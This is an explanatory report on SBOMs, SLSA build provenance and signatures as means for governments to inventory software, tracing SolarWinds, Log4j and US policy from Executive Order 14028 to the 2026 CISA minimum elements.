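# Software bills of materials and provenance frameworks as tools for knowing what a state runs

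## What the three tools record

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software and how they depend on one another. Since Executive Order 14028 of May 2021, the US government has promoted SBOMs as a way to find out what code it runs. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry specification that grades how fully operators record their builds and source code and how well both resist tampering. Sigstore is a free signing system that ties a signature to a verified identity and records the signature in a public log.

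Governments want these records because much of the code on their machines comes from people they have never dealt with, especially in AI systems but also in payroll systems.

### Packages inside packages

Programmers rarely write from scratch what someone else has already published. They download it as a *package*, a published unit of software, from a *registry*, a service that distributes packages, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. A *dependency* is outside software that a program needs. Most packages have dependencies of their own, so a developer who installs one package also gets its *transitive dependencies*, the dependencies of its dependencies, and so on. *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?* (Arafat, 2025) gives the example of a Java project whose developers declared 8 packages and ended up with 127.

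Arafat counted dependencies in 500 projects, 50 from each of ten registries. The JavaScript projects averaged about 84 dependencies, including some that only developers need, and the Python projects about 10. The sample consisted of popular packages, and a finished AI service combines a great many of these, so even one written in Python would have many more than 10 dependencies.

*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) attempts to measure the whole chain using a reference stack of 48 open-source projects, each with documented production use, that covers data collection, model training and serving the model to users. Those projects declare 4,664 packages and pull in 11,508 transitive ones, for roughly 392 million lines of code. The dependencies contain nearly four lines for every line in the projects an operator picks. A small agency's chatbot would need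 only a fraction of this stack, but the count is incomplete because it omits GPU drivers and the transitive dependencies of components written in C and C++.

The stack also mixes several kinds of component. Developers mostly see Python, but compiled libraries in languages such as C++ and Fortran do the heavy arithmetic. CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics processors (GPUs), sits below them, along with the GPU driver and the operating system. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that a driver update alone can change a model's outputs. An auditor with enough patience can read a training script, but cannot work out a model's behaviour by inspecting the numbers in the model file.

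Python's packaging hides part of this mixture. Most packages arrive as a "wheel", which Alpha-Omega (2025), a project that funds open-source security work, describes as essentially a zip file that the installer unpacks. Nothing compiles during installation, so package authors include compiled libraries, often ones that other people wrote. The package's metadata has no field for them. *PEP 770* (Larson, 2025), a proposal to change Python's packaging rules, calls these libraries "phantom dependencies" and gives the example of Pillow, a popular image-handling package whose wheel contains 16 bundled libraries. Two common scanning tools, Syft and Grype, detect none of them.

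Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications*, examined the top 100,000 packages on PyPI. About 2% of them (1,878) bundle outside libraries directly, but these affect 28% of PyPI through transitive dependencies. In one case, a package called scppin depends on igraph, whose wheel contains a copy of the XML library libxml2 that came from a Red Hat Linux package and has a known security flaw. A scanner that detects the copy may still report its vulnerabilities incorrectly, because Linux distributors often fix an old version without changing its upstream version number.

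In April 2025, Python's developers accepted Larson's remedy, a reserved folder inside each wheel where authors and build tools can place an SBOM for the bundled libraries. This helps document what is in the wheel, but not the software outside it. *Modelstamp* (2026), which presents a tool for checking a model file and its software environment before loading, lists native libraries, GPU runtimes and system packages among the things that may influence a model without appearing in the recorded Python packages.

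### One library, three records

Suppose an agency runs an AI service that sorts letters from the public. Somewhere inside it is version 2.4.1 of "examplelib", an invented Python package that cuts text into pieces for the model. Nobody at the agency chose examplelib; another package needed it. A shortened SBOM entry might look like this:

```
SBOM ENTRY
Name:        examplelib
Version:     2.4.1
Producer:    Examplelib Project
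Identifier:  pkg:pypi/examplelib@2.4.1
Hash:        SHA-256  4f9c...e21a
Needed by:   letter-sorter 1.8
```

The entry records what the software contains. Its fields follow *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published in July 2026 with 17 partner organisations. CISA describes an SBOM as a nested inventory, "a list of ingredients", and wants it to cover transitive dependencies at every depth, with gaps marked as unknown. One element added since the 2021 version is the *hash*, a short fingerprint computed from a file, which changes if the file changes. CISA also notes that AI systems may need further elements, such as the information that AI engineers put in "model cards".

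The entry contains nothing about where the file came from. For that there is *provenance*, a record of where, from what source and by what process a file came into being. SLSA's recommended format carries it as an *attestation*, a signed statement about a piece of software:

```
PROVENANCE
File:         SHA-256  4f9c...e21a
Source:       official examplelib repository, commit 83d0...
Build steps:  release script in the same repository
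Builder:      ExampleBuild (hosted build service)
Signer:       ExampleBuild
```

Provenance records how software was made. SLSA's documentation compares an SBOM to a food ingredient label, and SLSA to the food-handling rules and tamper-proof seal that make the label believable. Provenance does not replace an SBOM, because its list of dependencies is only "best-effort" and need not include their versions.

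Finally there is the plain signature on the file:

```
SIGNATURE
File:    SHA-256  4f9c...e21a
Signer:  Examplelib Project release pipeline
Result:  valid
```

A signature records who vouches for a file. The signer uses a secret key to compute a value from the file, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the key's holder signed that exact file. According to SLSA, a bare signature carries a single bit of information, and the signer and the verifier have to agree beforehand on what it means, such as "we released this" or "this passed our tests". An attestation includes that meaning as an explicit statement, and its signature shows only who made the statement.

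An SBOM can also carry a signature. According to CISA, the SBOM author's signature assures a recipient that the named author signed the list and that nobody altered it afterwards. The signature does not show that the list was accurate and complete when it was signed, and the minimum elements leave that question out of scope.

### Flaws and sabotage

Software can be dangerous because it contains a *vulnerability*, which is an accidental flaw, or *malicious code*, which someone added deliberately. An SBOM works very differently against the two.

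Suppose a researcher discovers that an odd character makes examplelib 2.4.1 crash in a way that lets an outsider take over the machine. The researcher reports the flaw, and a public vulnerability database lists it with the package's name and affected versions. Software at the agency compares the database with the agency's SBOMs, finds a match in the letter-sorting service and alerts the staff to update it. According to CISA, a recipient should also be able to conclude that a newly reported flaw does not affect them if the flawed component is not on the list. SBOMs suit this job best, but they do it only as well as the list is complete, which is why phantom dependencies matter.

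Now suppose that 2.4.1 contains code that copies passwords to an attacker's server. On the day of release no database has an entry for it, because only the attacker knows about it and wants to keep it secret. The same comparison returns nothing, just as it would for a harmless package. Once somebody finds the malware and publishes a warning, the agency can use the SBOM to look up where it installed 2.4.1, but the attacker may have collected the passwords long before then.

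It therefore helps to put three separate tests to each tool:

- **List:** does it name the component?
- **Reveal:** does it signal that the component is malicious?
- **Stop:** does it prevent anyone from installing the component?

A tool can pass one test and fail the next. Provenance that names the wrong source repository is a warning sign, but the package will still be installed if no person or program checks the provenance first. SLSA says explicitly that its build track mitigates threats "when the consumer verifies artifacts against expectations", which requires someone to have written those expectations down.

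### Three ways to poison examplelib

How well the tools do on these tests depends on where the attacker got in. The table shows what the agency would find in each record if 2.4.1 were malicious.

| Point of compromise | SBOM entry | Provenance | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author | Same name and version; hash of the malicious file | Official repository and builder; the listed commit contains the malicious code | Valid, expected signer |
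| The build pipeline | Same name and version; hash of the altered file | Can look normal: official repository, harmless commit | Valid, expected signer |
| The publishing account | Same name and version; hash of the attacker's file | Missing, or with the wrong source or builder | Missing, or from another signer |

In the SBOM column, only the hash differs from what an uncompromised 2.4.1 would have had. That difference alone would not alert the agency, because every new release has a new hash and the agency has no uncompromised copy to compare. In all three cases, the SBOM passes the list test and fails the other two.

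If the author is the attacker, or someone has taken over the author's account on the source repository, every record is true and the package is still malicious, because the official pipeline built what was in the official repository. According to SLSA, its controls cannot directly mitigate a producer who sets out to harm users, so users need some other reason to trust the producer. Requiring a second person to approve each change can stop a lone intruder, but SLSA does not address reviewers who approve changes without reading them. Provenance is still of some use after an attack, because it leads investigators to the exact change that introduced the malicious code.

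The *build pipeline* is the automated service that turns source code into a published package. An attacker inside it can alter the program during the build, so anyone who inspects the repository still sees clean code. The pipeline then signs the altered package as usual. How convincing the provenance looks depends on how far the attacker got and how well the build service protects its signing key, which is much of what SLSA's levels measure. If examplelib has a *reproducible build*, one that an independent party can repeat to get an identical file, a second builder can check the package without trusting the pipeline by repeating the build and comparing hashes. A mismatch would expose the tampering, unless the same attacker had also compromised the second builder. SLSA makes reproducible builds optional.

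With a stolen *publishing account*, the attacker skips the pipeline and uploads a file from their own laptop. SLSA rates this as the most direct threat because it is the easiest to carry out, and provenance helps most against it. The attacker cannot get ExampleBuild to sign a statement that it built the file from the official source. An installer that requires such a statement will refuse the package, which passes both the reveal and the stop test, but one that treats provenance as optional will let the file through. The installer must also check that the signer is the expected one, because the attacker can produce a valid signature under another identity.

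### SolarWinds

The attack that did most to put these issues on the US government's agenda went through a build pipeline. The attackers broke into SolarWinds, a Texas company whose Orion program many federal agencies used to monitor their networks. *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, dates the intrusion to as early as January 2019. The federal government later attributed it to the Russian Foreign Intelligence Service.

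The intruders made a trial run in October 2019 to see whether they could insert code into Orion. According to SolarWinds' timeline, they began inserting a backdoor, now known as Sunburst, into real releases on 20 February 2020. A purpose-built program, Sunspot, inserted the backdoor during the company's automated build, and SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* reports that the intruders never modified the source code repository. Krebs on Security (2021) reported that SolarWinds then signed the compromised update and sent it out through its normal update process. The intruders removed their code in June, and the company did not recognise what had happened until December, after the security firm FireEye had detected an intrusion into its own systems.

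Nearly 18,000 customers received the update, according to GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response*, but SolarWinds estimates that the attackers hacked fewer than 100 of them through the backdoor. Several federal agencies were among those breached.

An SBOM for the spring 2020 release would have listed Orion's components and shown nothing wrong. Sunburst had no name or version that an SBOM could list, and for almost ten months no database could have matched it. Checking the signature would, if anything, have given false assurance, because the signature was genuine. Provenance might have helped, but only if it came from a build service that the intruders did not control. SLSA claims only that its higher build levels would have made it harder for them to forge the provenance and keep their access. SolarWinds responded by applying the logic of reproducible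 builds, and now builds its software in three separate environments, with separate credentials, and compares the results.

President Biden signed Executive Order 14028 on 12 May 2021. The White House announcement, *President Signs Executive Order Charting New Course to Improve the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2021), listed SolarWinds first among the incidents that had prompted the order. Its passage on software described the problem as products "shipped with significant vulnerabilities that our adversaries exploit". Sunburst, however, was code the adversary had written, not a vulnerability SolarWinds had overlooked.

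## What the US government required, and what agencies did with it

The US government has never required an SBOM for all the software it uses. Executive Order 14028 moved toward such a requirement, but the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that tells agencies how to carry out presidential orders, set a weaker one. In September 2022 it told agencies to collect a *self-attestation* from their software vendors, a vendor's own declaration that it follows secure development practices. Agencies could also ask for an SBOM. In January 2026 OMB stopped requiring agencies to collect self-attestations.

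### What section 4 asked for

Section 4 of *Executive Order 14028* (Biden, 2021) dealt with the software supply chain, mostly by directing other officials to write documents. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards for the government, had to publish guidance on ten subjects. The seventh was "providing a purchaser a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM) for each product", either directly or on a public website. Two others concerned provenance: vendors should keep accurate and current data on the origin of their code and components, and they should vouch for the integrity and provenance of the open-source software in their products "to the extent practicable".

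The guidance was supposed to become binding in two ways. First, within 30 days of its publication, OMB had to take steps to make agencies comply with it when they bought software. Second, the Secretary of Homeland Security would propose contract language to the council that oversees the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for federal purchasing. If the council changed the FAR, agencies would remove noncompliant products from their existing contracts.

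The order left room at each step to require less than an SBOM for every product sold to the government, although a vendor reading it in May 2021 could reasonably have expected to owe one for each. NIST had to issue "standards, procedures, or criteria regarding" SBOMs, which fell short of requiring everyone to supply one, and the council had to amend the FAR only "as appropriate".

The order's provenance requirement is looser than SLSA's. Biden explained the word as "i.e., origin", so a vendor might have met the requirement with a spreadsheet of download addresses. Section 4 does not mention signed records of individual builds. The first of the ten subjects, secure development environments, best fits the SolarWinds attack. Under it, Biden asked for separate build environments, stronger authentication and monitoring.

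The uses Biden gave for SBOMs in the order's definitions all concern vulnerabilities, updates or licences. He did not suggest that an SBOM would expose planted code. He wrote that an operator can use one to "quickly and easily determine" whether a newly discovered vulnerability puts it at risk, and that SBOMs become more valuable in a shared repository that other programs can search.

### The first minimum elements

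The order gave the Commerce Department 60 days to decide what an SBOM must contain. The department published *The Minimum Elements For a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* on 12 July 2021. The document drew on talks that the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) had run with industry since 2018.

The Commerce Department chose seven data fields for an SBOM. Five describe a component: its supplier, name, version, other identifiers and dependency relationships. The other two give the SBOM's author and the time of its creation. The fields help a reader identify a listed component or trace where the list came from, but they do not help the reader check whether the file on the machine is the one the supplier made.

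The Commerce Department called hashes a key foundation for trust in the supply chain, but it only recommended them because they were awkward to standardise. The same component has one hash as source code and another as a finished program, and an analyst who works backwards from a finished product may never see the original file. The department also encouraged suppliers to explore signing their SBOMs, but it did not include signatures in its minimum requirements for SBOMs.

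The rule on depth was also lenient. An SBOM only had to list the top-level dependencies, with enough detail for a reader to look for the rest. In the letter-sorting service from the previous section, examplelib was included because another package needed it, so a vendor could have met the 2021 minimum without naming it. Commerce admitted that some uses need a complete or nearly complete list, especially "proving the negative", or showing that a flawed component is nowhere on the network. Authors had to mark where their knowledge stopped, and readers were to assume that a list was incomplete unless its author stated otherwise.

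Commerce said buyers should also tolerate the occasional honest error, but not "intentional obfuscation or willful ignorance". It asked even less of cloud providers, recommending that in the short run they assert that they have an SBOM internally and can act on it. An agency that rents an AI model through a cloud service would then know that an SBOM exists, but would not see its contents.

Commerce's document described the elements of a good SBOM for anyone who asked for one. Commerce left procurement rules out of the document's scope and wrote that the elements should not be read as new federal requirements.

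### Log4j

Five months later, a flaw in Log4j put "quickly and easily" to a real test. Log4j is a free Java library that programs use to log their activity. A feature that volunteers added in 2013 let an attacker send a program specially written text that, once Log4j recorded it, made the program fetch and run the attacker's code. An engineer at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, reported the flaw privately on 24 November 2021. It became public on 9 December, and analysts at NIST gave it the highest possible severity score.

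The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) reconstructs what followed. The Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, was set up under Executive Order 14028. Biden had told it to begin with the SolarWinds incident of December 2020, the sabotage that prompted the order, but its first review was of Log4j, which was an accident.

Developers had built Log4j into thousands of other packages, and nobody had a list of where it was. Within five days of the disclosure, the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempts a second to exploit the flaw. CISA ordered civilian agencies to deal with it within two weeks and set up a public catalogue of affected products so defenders could look up what they had bought. One cabinet department told the Board it had spent 33,000 hours on Log4j, about a year's work for 16 people. That figure covers the whole response,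 including repairs, and the Board did not separately report the time spent finding affected systems.

An SBOM should have worked well here, because the component had a name, the flaw had a public identifier, and the developers had announced which versions were affected. But when the Board spoke to groups representing organisations that already used SBOMs, none reported having used them to find vulnerable copies of Log4j. The Board blamed inconsistent field descriptions, missing version numbers, and a resulting lack of software that could process the lists automatically.

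This is fairly weak evidence against SBOMs in general, because the minimum elements were only five months old and the Board expected the tools to improve. It is better evidence that having the lists is not enough. The Board found that the organisations that coped best already understood where they used Log4j and had people and procedures ready to act on that knowledge. Industry experts also warned the Board that cataloguing components in this much depth can take a prohibitive amount of labour.

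The Board's recommendations went further than OMB would go. It wanted OMB and the FAR council to minimise the government's use of software without provenance and dependency information, on a timeframe set by OMB. It noted that federal agencies had no central inventory of their open-source and proprietary software, and suggested that CISA study whether to build one. It also recommended that CISA help agencies map their direct and indirect dependencies.

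### A form for the vendor to sign

OMB director Shalanda Young responded to the order on 14 September 2022, two months after the Log4j review. Her memo, *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain* (Young, 2022), usually cited as M-22-18, required agencies to obtain a self-attestation from the producer before using its software. It applied to software developed after the memo's date, and to older software once it had a major version change.

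An acceptable self-attestation had to include the producer's name, a description of the products it covered, and a statement that the producer followed the practices on a standard form. Young preferred one attestation for a whole company or product line, so that many agencies could reuse it. This saved paperwork, but the attestation was not tied to any particular release.

Young wrote that an SBOM "may be required by the agency", depending on how critical the software was or on the agency's judgement. An agency that asked for one had to keep a copy unless the vendor published it, and the SBOM had to be in a standard format. Young told agencies to plan training for staff who would review and validate attestations and other evidence, but she did not tell them to compare SBOMs with vulnerability databases or check whether the lists were complete.

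Vendors that could not truthfully sign the whole form could instead identify the practices they did not follow, explain how they reduced the risk and submit a plan for improvement. An agency that found this satisfactory could still use the software. Self-attestation was the minimum, and agencies could also require an assessment by an outside body for their most critical purchases.

The form does little against malicious code. A vendor can sign it in good faith without knowing that an intruder has taken over its build pipeline. The form names no components, so it fails the list test, and nothing in it would reveal a backdoor. Agencies could use it to exclude a vendor that admits to careless practices and has no acceptable plan to improve them. This may well be useful, since careless vendors are easier to break into, but a clean record of practices is a poor substitute for inspecting the product.

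### Software outside the rule

Young originally gave agencies 270 days to collect attestations for critical software, which set a deadline of 11 June 2023. Two days before that deadline, *Update to Memorandum M-22-18, Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain* (Young, 2023) postponed it. Agencies would now have three months from the approval of the standard form to collect attestations for critical software, and six months for all other software. The form was approved in March 2024, so agencies had until September 2024 to finish, three years and four months after Biden signed the order.

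Under the 2023 memorandum, M-23-16, only the producer of the finished product had to sign. Agencies did not need anything from the producers of its components, whether open-source or proprietary. Young reasoned that the final producer is best placed to secure the product, and that the practices on the form already included keeping provenance data for third-party code. A broader rule would probably have been unworkable, because a large AI system can contain thousands of packages, many written by volunteers who have no contract with the government and no reason to fill in its forms.

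Three other exemptions matter for machine learning in particular:

- **Open-source software that an agency downloads directly.** This was outside NIST's guidance from the start.
- **Free proprietary software, such as web browsers.** Young pointed out that users have no chance to negotiate with the producer.
- **Software that an agency develops itself.** Young expected agencies to follow secure practices, but nobody had to attest to them. Contractors' work could count as the agency's own if the agency controlled development throughout.

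If the agency's own data scientists had built the letter-sorting service with packages from PyPI, M-22-18 would have required no attestation for the service or for examplelib. If the agency had bought the same service from a company, that company would have signed one form covering the whole product, including examplelib. In neither case would anyone have had to give the agency a list that included examplelib.

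M-23-16 was stricter in one respect. If a vendor could not sign the attestation, an agency that wanted to keep using the product now had to accept the vendor's plan and also seek an extension from OMB. If the agency found the plan unsatisfactory or failed to ask OMB, it had to stop using the product. This was the firmest rule in either memorandum for keeping software out of government, but it depended on vendors disclosing their own shortcomings.

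### Sixteen tasks out of seventeen

GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2024) gives the most complete official tally of how the government carried out the order. GAO identified 55 leadership and oversight requirements for CISA, NIST and OMB to implement, and found that they had fully completed 49. It marked 16 software supply chain requirements as complete and one as partly complete.

GAO's near-complete tally covered tasks assigned to the central bodies, and many of the tasks in section 4 consisted of issuing a document, such as the minimum elements for an SBOM. An agency that had never opened an SBOM would not have lowered the score. Even by this measure, CISA's list of the kinds of software that count as critical was a conspicuous gap. The trade site ExecutiveGov reported that GAO recommended CISA issue the list. Biden had wanted it by the summer of 2021, and M-22-18 made critical software the first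 priority for attestations.

In M-23-16, Young promised to collect the number of products at each agency that did not meet the minimum practices, along with the number of extensions, waivers and improvement plans. Because these figures covered only exceptions to the attestation rule, OMB would not have learned from them how many agencies asked for SBOMs, how many read them, or how many checked one against the software it described. Neither memorandum required agencies to report this information, which made it difficult for OMB to learn whether SBOMs were helping.

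### OMB changes its mind

In January 2025, a few days before leaving office, President Biden tried to add checks on vendors' attestations. Executive Order 14144 called for contract terms requiring vendors to send CISA their attestations in machine-readable form, with supporting evidence, and for CISA to validate a sample. President Trump removed those provisions in June 2025 with Executive Order 14306.

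The attestation rule lasted until 23 January 2026, when Russell Vought, OMB's director under Trump, rescinded both of Young's memoranda in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026). He wrote that M-22-18 had "imposed unproven and burdensome software accounting processes that prioritized compliance over genuine security investments". He also complained that the policy had distracted agencies from working out requirements that suited their own risks and had neglected insecure hardware.

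Under the new memorandum, M-26-05, each agency head decides how to make sure software is safe. Agencies may keep using the attestation form. They may also require vendors by contract to supply a current SBOM on request. For cloud platforms, Vought advised them to specify an SBOM of the software running in production. He referred them to CISA's draft of the new minimum elements for more detail. The old regime's requirement that agencies keep a complete inventory of their software remains mandatory, and it now covers their hardware too.

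Agencies could choose to request an SBOM in 2022 and still can, so the legal position has hardly changed. Vought's wording also confirms that no general purchasing rule had required SBOMs in the meantime, since he would have had little reason to invite agencies to adopt a contract term that already bound every vendor. His advice on cloud platforms is, if anything, more demanding than Commerce's 2021 recommendation, because it calls for the SBOM itself rather than the provider's assurance that one exists.

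Vendors no longer face a government-wide attestation requirement. The law firm Wiley noted in *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate in Favor of a Risk-Based Approach* (2026) that the attestation had created some uncertainty for contractors. Vendors may still face different demands from different agencies, the problem that Young's single reusable form was meant to solve.

### Ten new fields

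On 29 July 2026, six months after the repeal, CISA published the new minimum elements jointly with partners including the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity authorities of 13 other countries. The new version kept the seven fields from 2021, with some new names and definitions, and added ten.

| New field | What it records | What it helps a recipient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Component hash value and component hash algorithm | The fingerprint of the component's executable file, and the method for computing it | Whether the file on the machine is the file on the list |
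| SBOM author signature | The author's digital signature on the SBOM | Who wrote the list, and whether anyone has altered it |
| SBOM generation context | Whether the author made the list before, during or after the build | How closely the list is likely to match the finished product |
| SBOM tool name and SBOM tool version | The program that produced the list | Whether the list may have that program's known faults |
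| SBOM version | Which edition of the list this is | Whether a correction has replaced it |
| SBOM data format name and SBOM data format version | The file format | How to read the list |
| Component license | The legal terms of use | Whether the organisation may use the component |

The two hash fields and the signature are the most relevant to trust. A hash lets an agency tell apart two files with the same name and version number, which the 2021 fields could not do. If investigators publish the hash of a poisoned file after an attack, the agency can search for that exact file. However, an SBOM author who has no access to the finished file may still mark the hash as unknown.

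The generation context and tool fields help a reader judge how far to trust the list, since a list made from source code may differ from what the build service put into the product. The version, format and licence fields are for bookkeeping, and most of the older fields still serve to identify the component. None of the 17 fields records a judgement on whether a component is harmful.

CISA made the coverage rule much stricter. The 2021 minimum covered only top-level dependencies because, as CISA now explains, the tools of the time could not do much better. The new minimum covers every component, including all transitive dependencies, with separate entries when a product contains several copies of a component that differ in their details. If a programmer has pasted in code from another project, the SBOM's author should track that code as a dependency, so that a later warning about the original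 project also leads to the copy. An SBOM may leave out files that are not code, an exception that could matter for AI because it might cover a model's weights. CISA and its G7 partners issued separate guidance on SBOMs for AI in May 2026.

SBOM authors may still leave gaps, but they now have to describe them more precisely. In 2021 they only had to show where their knowledge of dependencies ended. The 2026 document distinguishes information the author does not have from information the author is withholding. It also calls for authors to set up a process for questions about anything they redact for security reasons. A recipient may treat an SBOM as incomplete if its author withholds essential data. The distinction helps buyers because the two kinds of gap call for different responses. A firmer contract may be enough when a vendor is keeping a supplier's name confidential, but a vendor's not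 knowing what is in its own product is itself a problem.

CISA also stopped asking buyers to tolerate mistakes. It argues that tools have improved so much since 2021 that recipients "can expect SBOM data to be accurate", and that authors should correct errors promptly. Experiments on those tools, described in a later section, give reason to be more careful. CISA itself suggests that recipients use binary analysis, which examines the finished program, to look for components missing from the list.

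CISA's document adds detail but is not binding. CISA writes that the minimum elements "do not create new requirements", and it uses "should" where Commerce in 2021 often used "must". The elements matter to a federal agency only if it decides to ask for an SBOM and writes them into the contract.

### Is the list worth the trouble?

Vought and CISA disagree less about SBOMs than the word "unproven" suggests. M-22-18 never made SBOMs compulsory, and M-26-05 includes a suggested contract term for agencies that want them. Vought was criticizing the policy as a whole, and its main burden was the attestation. "Software accounting" is a slightly odd name for the attestation, because the requirement most like accounting is the complete inventory, which Vought kept.

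Vought's complaint about compliance still has some force. Agencies had to collect declarations that vendors wrote about themselves, usually covering a whole company or product line, and negotiate plans and extensions for vendors that could not sign. This took time that could have gone to repairs or testing. After more than three years, the government had published no measure of whether the forms had prevented any break-ins. But Vought offered no measure of the burden either, and cited no audit or study showing that agencies would use the time better if OMB let them decide how to spend it. The final deadline had also been in force for only fifteen or sixteen months, which was little time to show whether the forms worked.

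CISA and its partners argue that a modern organisation runs too much software for people to assess by hand, so any defence has to begin with data that a machine can process. When an organisation finds a flawed component in its SBOMs, it can read the vendor's advisory to learn whether the flaw affects that product, since many component flaws cause no harm in the products that contain them. CISA says that organisations with SBOMs can respond significantly faster than those without them, but it gives no measurements. It also concedes that SBOMs "will not resolve all software security and supply chain concerns".

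The Log4j case partly supports both views. The 33,000 hours show how much work a widespread flaw can cause when nobody has good records. But none of the SBOM users the Board consulted had found Log4j with an SBOM, which shows that a list is of little use if its data are poor and no program reads it.

Vought retained the inventory but did not specify how deep it should go. An agency with an inventory of products would know that it owns a letter-sorting service, but it would need either an SBOM or someone to take the product apart to find out whether Log4j or examplelib is inside. CISA has the better argument on this point, but only for flaws and attacks that are already known.

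The European Union, by contrast, has written SBOMs into law. Its 2024 Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of "products with digital elements" to include an SBOM in their technical documentation, whoever the customer is. The regulation as adopted applies in full from December 2027. The SBOM must cover at least the top-level dependencies, a depth similar to the American minimum of 2021. Market authorities can demand to see the SBOM, but manufacturers do not have to publish it or give it to customers, so a ministry that buys the product may still have to negotiate for a copy.

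## What SLSA levels guarantee

A SLSA level is a claim about a particular file or a particular revision of source code. If a vendor advertises a product as "Build Level 3", the claim covers how one build produced one file. It does not cover the vendor's other products or the packages inside this one.

SLSA groups its levels into *tracks*, each for one part of the supply chain. The Build Track has three levels and covers the step from source code to finished package. SLSA (2025) added the Source Track in version 1.2 that November. It has four levels and covers how the source code was created and changed. Anything that doesn't meet Level 1 is at Level 0.

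The first draft, version 0.1, had a single set of four levels that combined source and build rules. For version 1.0, the SLSA project kept roughly the build rules from the first three levels and postponed the rest. It described the result as more stable but "less ambitious". So "SLSA 3" in an old contract is a broader claim than "Build Level 3" in a new one.

### The three build levels

SLSA divides the work between a *producer*, who releases the software, and a *build platform*, the service that runs the build pipeline, including its hardware and staff.

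At Build Level 1, the producer of examplelib builds it the same way every time, so that others can learn what a normal build looks like, and passes the provenance on to users. The build platform, which can be the author's own laptop, must write the provenance automatically, naming the builder, the process and the main inputs, but does not have to sign it. A user can learn how the producer thinks the build went, which helps with debugging and catches honest mistakes, such as a release built from a commit that never reached the official repository. SLSA describes this level as "trivial to bypass or forge", so the user has to trust the producer and anyone who could have edited the provenance before it arrived.

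At Level 2, the producer builds on a hosted platform that generates and signs the provenance. A user who checks the signature and the file's hash can infer that nobody has changed the file or the record since the build. The user can be less certain about what happened during the build. The platform must have some control to stop the people who run builds from tampering with the provenance, but SLSA sets no minimum strength for that control and warns that an attack may be easy. Level 2 is meant to deter people with something to lose, such as an employee who could be fired. In a post about a May 2026 attack, SLSA explained that at Level 2 the user trusts each developer, because a developer who can influence the pipeline can compromise the build.

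At Level 3, the producer's only new task is to choose a platform that qualifies. The platform must keep builds from influencing one another or reaching its signing key. Its *control plane*, the part that starts builds and that builds cannot control, must generate or verify every field in the provenance except the names and hashes of the finished files. A user can then infer that a file came from the stated source by the stated process. This inference depends heavily on the platform, but no longer on every developer keeping an honest record. Someone who stole the project's upload password would also have to break into the platform to produce convincing provenance. SLSA recommends Level 3 for most software releases, although existing platforms usually need significant changes to reach it.

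Builds on the same platform can have different SLSA levels. GitHub, the code-hosting company, rates its attestations on their own at Level 2. Developers can reach Level 3 by running the build in a "reusable workflow", a script shared by many repositories that isolates the build from the project calling it. According to SLSA, this shifts trust from each developer to whoever controls the shared workflow.

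### Keeping builds apart

A Level 3 platform has to guarantee five things about isolation:

- No build can read the platform's secrets, such as the key that signs provenance.
- Two builds running at the same time cannot affect each other, for example by altering each other's memory.
- No build can leave anything behind that affects a later one, so each build gets a fresh environment.
- No build can plant a false entry in a cache that another build uses.
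- The platform opens no service through which an outsider could influence a build remotely, unless the provenance records every such interaction.

The least obvious rule concerns the *cache*, which stores intermediate results so that later builds can skip work. In SLSA's example, an attacker compiles a program's login code with an option that makes the access check always succeed. If the platform indexes the cached result only by the source file's hash, the next legitimate build uses the compromised result, while its provenance still points to the unmodified source. To prevent this, the platform must also index results by the compiler and its options, and must not let builds write to the cache freely. A poisoned cache was one step in the TanStack attack of May 2026, discussed in a later section.

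These rules protect a well-intentioned build from interference, but they do not restrict the producer's own build script, which may download and run a program from any website or send work to a machine outside the platform's trust boundary. The fourth level of version 0.1 required builds to use a fixed and complete set of inputs, but version 1.2 has no Build Level 4.

### Who checks the platform?

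Level 3 does not protect against a malicious insider at the build platform. SLSA therefore gives users a list of questions to ask the platform's operator, such as how many employees have privileged access and whether anyone can open a remote session into a running build. The operator can have an outside auditor certify its answers, or it can attest to them itself, in which case it should publish the evidence.

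A claim of SLSA Level 3 may rest on the build platform's own answers about itself, a weakness it shares with the form that US agencies collected from vendors under M-22-18. Relying on platforms is still better than relying on vendors, because there are far fewer platforms and an expert's thorough examination of one benefits everyone who uses its output.

Some engineers want to reduce this trust with hardware. The highest level of SLSA's draft *Build Environment track* would have builds run in a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area of a processor that even the machine's administrators cannot read or alter through software. Arko and Asad (2026), in *Kettle*, describe a tool that does this, made by their company, Confidential.ai. The processor signs a report containing the hash of the provenance, so the user relies on AMD or Intel rather than the company running the build. An attacker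 with physical possession of the machine and specialist equipment could still defeat this protection. Arko and Asad also write that attestation proves how a build ran, "not software intent", so it does not help with malicious source code.

### Inside a provenance record

The provenance entry for examplelib earlier in the report was a simplified one. In SLSA's recommended format it would have these main fields:

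| Field | For examplelib 2.4.1 | At Build Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| `subject` | Package file, SHA-256 4f9c...e21a | The build itself may supply the hash |
| `builder.id` | ExampleBuild, hosted machines | Required; the user matches it to the signer |
| `buildType` | ExampleBuild release template | Required; explains how to read the parameters |
| `externalParameters` | Official repository, tag v2.4.1, release script | Must be complete; the user checks them |
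| `internalParameters` | Settings chosen by ExampleBuild | Optional; the user need not check them |
| `resolvedDependencies` | Commit 83d0..., build tools, other packages | Best effort; may have gaps |
| `metadata` | Run number, start and finish times | Optional |
| `byproducts` | Build log | Optional |

The `externalParameters` matter most for security, because whoever starts the build sets them. One unusual compiler option can change what a program does even if its source code stays the same. SLSA advises platforms to keep these parameters few and simple. If they include a long list of commands that changes with every release, nobody can know in advance what the correct list is.

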